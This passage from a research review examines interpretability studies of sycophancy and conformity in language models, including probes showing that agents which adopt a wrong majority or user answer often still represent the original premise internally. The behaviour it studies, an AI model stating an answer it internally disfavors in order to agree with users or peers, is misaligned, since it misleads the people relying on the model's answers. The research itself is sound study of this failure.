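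A correct answer can also become less probable partway through a model's written reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) stopped four reasoning models after each sentence and compared the probabilities of the correct answer and the one the user had suggested. In one example, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then proposed a wrong answer to a question about tectonic plates. The logarithm of the correct answer's probability divided by the wrong answer's was +5.4 until the model brought up the village, and that sentence lowered it to −2.4. If the logarithms are natural, the correct answer went from being about 220 times as probable as the wrong one to about one eleventh as probable. For such models, reports of retained probability need to specify the point in the reasoning where it was measured, as well as the layer and position.

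### Noticing that the user is wrong

A model could also detect that a claim is false without retrieving the correct answer, much as a person may doubt that Sydney is Australia's capital without remembering Canberra. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for such a signal in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and again by how much it differed between users with correct and incorrect opinions. The two rankings shared a median of 67% of their top heads.

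Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%. The heads evidently help the model resist a mistaken user, but they may not be where it detects falsehood, since it could still judge statements without them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also stayed the same, but at 50%, which is no better than guessing on true-or-false questions.

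These results at least partly support the title's claim that models detect the error, but they do not show that the models retain the correct answer. The heads' output distinguishes right claims from wrong ones, which could be enough to reject "Sydney" without favouring "Canberra" over "Melbourne".

### A control that failed

*Silent Dissent*, by Ziang Ni and Peng Zou, is the most direct attempt to find out whether a model still represents an answer it has abandoned. They studied groups of agents (instances of a language model) that exchange answers, and asked whether an agent that joins a wrong majority has changed the answer it represents internally or only the one it states.

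The researchers began with multiple-choice letters, as the other studies did. Among agents that gave in to the majority, the readout at the answer position ranked the original letter first in only about 6% of cases. The researchers also ran a positive control, in which a coordinator told the agent which letter to report regardless of its own answer. The two letters were known to differ, and a working readout should have ranked the agent's own letter first, but this one did so in 0 of 1,000 cases. The 6% figure therefore doesn't show that the agents in the other 94% of cases had been persuaded.

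The 6% is not evidence of persuasion, because a method that misses every known disagreement can't show that an agent has stopped disagreeing. The same control would help test the claim that authority erases correct answers. If the accuracy of Joswin and colleagues' probe also fell to 5% when someone simply instructed Gemma to write the wrong letter, the low accuracy would reflect the letter being written and would not be evidence that the model had lost the correct answer.

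### Reading a premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou then looked for an intermediate step instead of the answer. They used questions that combine two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" The intermediate entity, Spain, is called the bridge. The agent first answers "Madrid" by itself, then has to answer again after scripted peers all say "Rome". Nobody mentions Spain or Italy, so the agent can't copy either from the conversation.

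They kept only facts for which the model could complete both steps and the combined question, which left 3 to 9% of the dataset, depending on the model. At the position where the second answer begins, they checked whether the bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens of the J-lens. For comparison, they did the same with a control bridge, taken from another question of the same type:

$$\text{readout} = \text{hit@100}(\text{original bridge}) - \text{hit@100}(\text{control bridge})$$

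If Spain were in the top 100 in 30% of readings and the control country in 5%, the readout would be 0.25. The researchers averaged the readout over a range of layers chosen for each model on separate development questions with different bridges. They recorded their hypotheses and the chosen layers before collecting each model's test data. This pre-registration matters because a search over several dozen layers and two lenses would probably find an apparent effect by chance.

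The table gives the results for agents that switched to the answer of three peers:

| | Agents that gave in | J-lens, k = 100 | Logit lens, k = 100 | J-lens, k = 10 | J-lens, k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

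Three of the four models clearly still represented the original bridge while stating the majority's answer. Llama's 0.03 was statistically different from zero, but the researchers call it negligible. The 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B comes from only 54 agents, since that model rarely switched to the majority's answer. The Madrid example is not typical, because in three of the models no agent switched on a question about capitals. The results come mainly from questions about birthplaces and universities.

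The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes partly from how the researchers chose the layers. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, they chose layers where the J-lens had done better on the development questions. Gemma is the fairest test, because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens and had predicted no difference. The J-lens still gave 0.24 there, against 0.05 for the logit lens.

### How the rank threshold changes the result

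The choice of k has a large effect. Only Qwen3.5-4B appears to retain anything with k = 10, while all four models do with k = 500, including Llama. The researchers had planned to use k = 10, but it selected no layers on the first model's development questions. They switched to 100 before running any tests and kept it for every model, so they did not choose the threshold to improve the test results.

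Raising the threshold k can lower the readout. Qwen3.5-4B's readout fell from 0.85 at k = 100 to 0.70 at k = 500. The longer list still includes every original bridge that the shorter one did, so the control bridge must have entered it more often. Without the control, the longer list would have seemed to give stronger evidence.

Ni and Zou also compared the ranks without a threshold. Under the J-lens, the original bridge ranked above the control in all four models, by a factor of about 25 in Qwen3.5-4B, 7 in Gemma, 3.5 in Llama and 3 in Qwen3.6-27B. By this measure, the J-lens kept its advantage over the logit lens only in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama. The two lenses did about equally well in Qwen3.6-27B, and the logit lens did slightly better in Gemma. The logit lens had detected the bridge in these models too, but mostly outside the top 100.

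These figures are based on ranks, not retained probabilities. The bridge is also not the correct answer, and the model would not need to write it at that position even in a successful run.

### Hiding the agent's earlier answer

In the main experiment, the agent could still see that it had answered "Madrid" and might have worked backwards to Spain. The researchers therefore repeated the test, replacing the text of the earlier answer with a note that the agent had submitted one. In a third version, the agent had not answered before.

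| | Gave in, answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Readout, visible | Readout, hidden | Readout, no earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

With the agents' own answers hidden, all four models represented the bridge, so they can compute it from the question alone while stating the majority's answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, 0.43 is a better estimate than 0.85 because it comes from 591 agents, while the 0.85 comes from the few that gave in with their own answer visible. On questions where agents gave in whether or not their own answer was visible, hiding it lowered this model's readout by 0.44, so part of the 0.85 depended on seeing the answer.

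Llama's readout moved in the opposite direction, rising by 0.23 on the same questions once the answer was no longer visible. Someone who had run only the main experiment might have concluded that Llama, which also adopted the majority's answer most often, was the only model the majority had really persuaded.

A second positive control shows why that conclusion would have been unsafe. On the development questions, a coordinator required agents to give a wrong response regardless of what they believed, and nearly all complied. The original bridge then read 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when agents answered alone. Nobody had tried to persuade these agents, so a low readout is not evidence of persuasion, though a high one is still informative. An agent told what to write may not work out its own answer, and the bridge then doesn't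 appear.

This control is also evidence that the positive results don't arise just because the words "Sagrada Familia" bring up Spain in any model that reads them, whatever it is about to answer. The first entity was in the prompt under the coordinator's instruction too, but the bridge was barely detectable in three models.

### Does the premise still lead to the answer?

To see whether the agents could still use the bridge, Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and added the bridge's J-lens direction to their hidden states. They then checked whether the most probable next token was the start of the original answer:

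| Direction added | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original bridge | 41% | 19% |
| Control bridge | 8% | 9% |
| Random direction | 6% | 5% |

The original bridge restored at most 4% of answers in Gemma, no more than the control bridge, and none in Llama. Adding the direction of the original answer itself restored 66 to 98% of answers across all four models, so the method could change their output.

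The direction for "Spain" doesn't contain "Madrid", so the two Qwen models must have supplied the second step themselves, which means the majority had not destroyed the link between the country and its capital. The researchers added to the trace of Spain already present instead of removing it, so the result doesn't show that this trace was affecting the output. The figures also come from the best of several strengths, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, and for Qwen3.6-27B the confidence intervals of the original and control bridges meet.

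Gemma's bridge was about as readable as Qwen3.6-27B's, but adding more of it had no effect. The bridge may still play a role in Gemma, because a single direction at one position may not match the way Gemma uses it.

### Is a represented premise a belief?

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, in which people say what the group says, from private acceptance, in which they come to agree with it. Ni and Zou explicitly decline to call the bridge a belief, although it can be tempting to read it as an agent's private view. The title of Pandey's paper similarly says that models "know" they are wrong, but Pandey specifies that "lying" in the paper means only a measurable signal that separates true from false statements.

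One reason for caution is that agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the majority's answer. Its readout averaged 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 in Gemma and 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B, though the researchers didn't check whether individual agents represented both bridges at once. If representing Spain counted as believing that the answer depends on Spain, representing Italy should count as believing that it depends on Italy. But a model can clearly represent an entity because someone's answer involved it, without accepting any claim about it.

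An agent could also retain the premise without retaining the correct conclusion. For example, it could still represent Spain as the country in question but accept the majority's answer about its capital. This would be strange for a fact as well known as Madrid being the capital, but less so for an obscure university or birthplace.

A belief would normally influence more than one response, so follow-up questions can help show whether an agent that said "Rome" had only gone along with the group. It would be reasonable to say so if the agent then named Spanish as the country's language and planned a trip there through Spain. If it answered as though the country were Italy, it would have accepted the group's answer more fully. The injection results for the two Qwen models provide limited evidence of this kind. They show that the bridge can still lead to its usual consequence, but they cover only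 one kind of question and required outside intervention.

Counting votes gives a practical test of whether the hidden representation is the agent's better judgement. Ni and Zou let three copies of each model debate up to 400 questions without a script. For every agent, they recorded the stated answer and a "latent vote", which was the candidate answer with the best average rank under the J-lens. After the first round of debate, the majority was right this often:

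| | Stated answers | Latent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 81% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 69% |

In the first round, stated answers were at least as accurate as latent votes in every model, and this held in later rounds for three of them. In Qwen3.6-27B, stated accuracy fell to 30% in the second round and recovered only to 44% in the third, while the accuracy of its latent votes stayed between 66% and 69%. Of the 648 agents that were right after the first round, 414 switched to an answer no other agent had given and only two adopted a peer's, so conformity doesn't explain the fall. The researchers also ruled out garbled output and have no other explanation.
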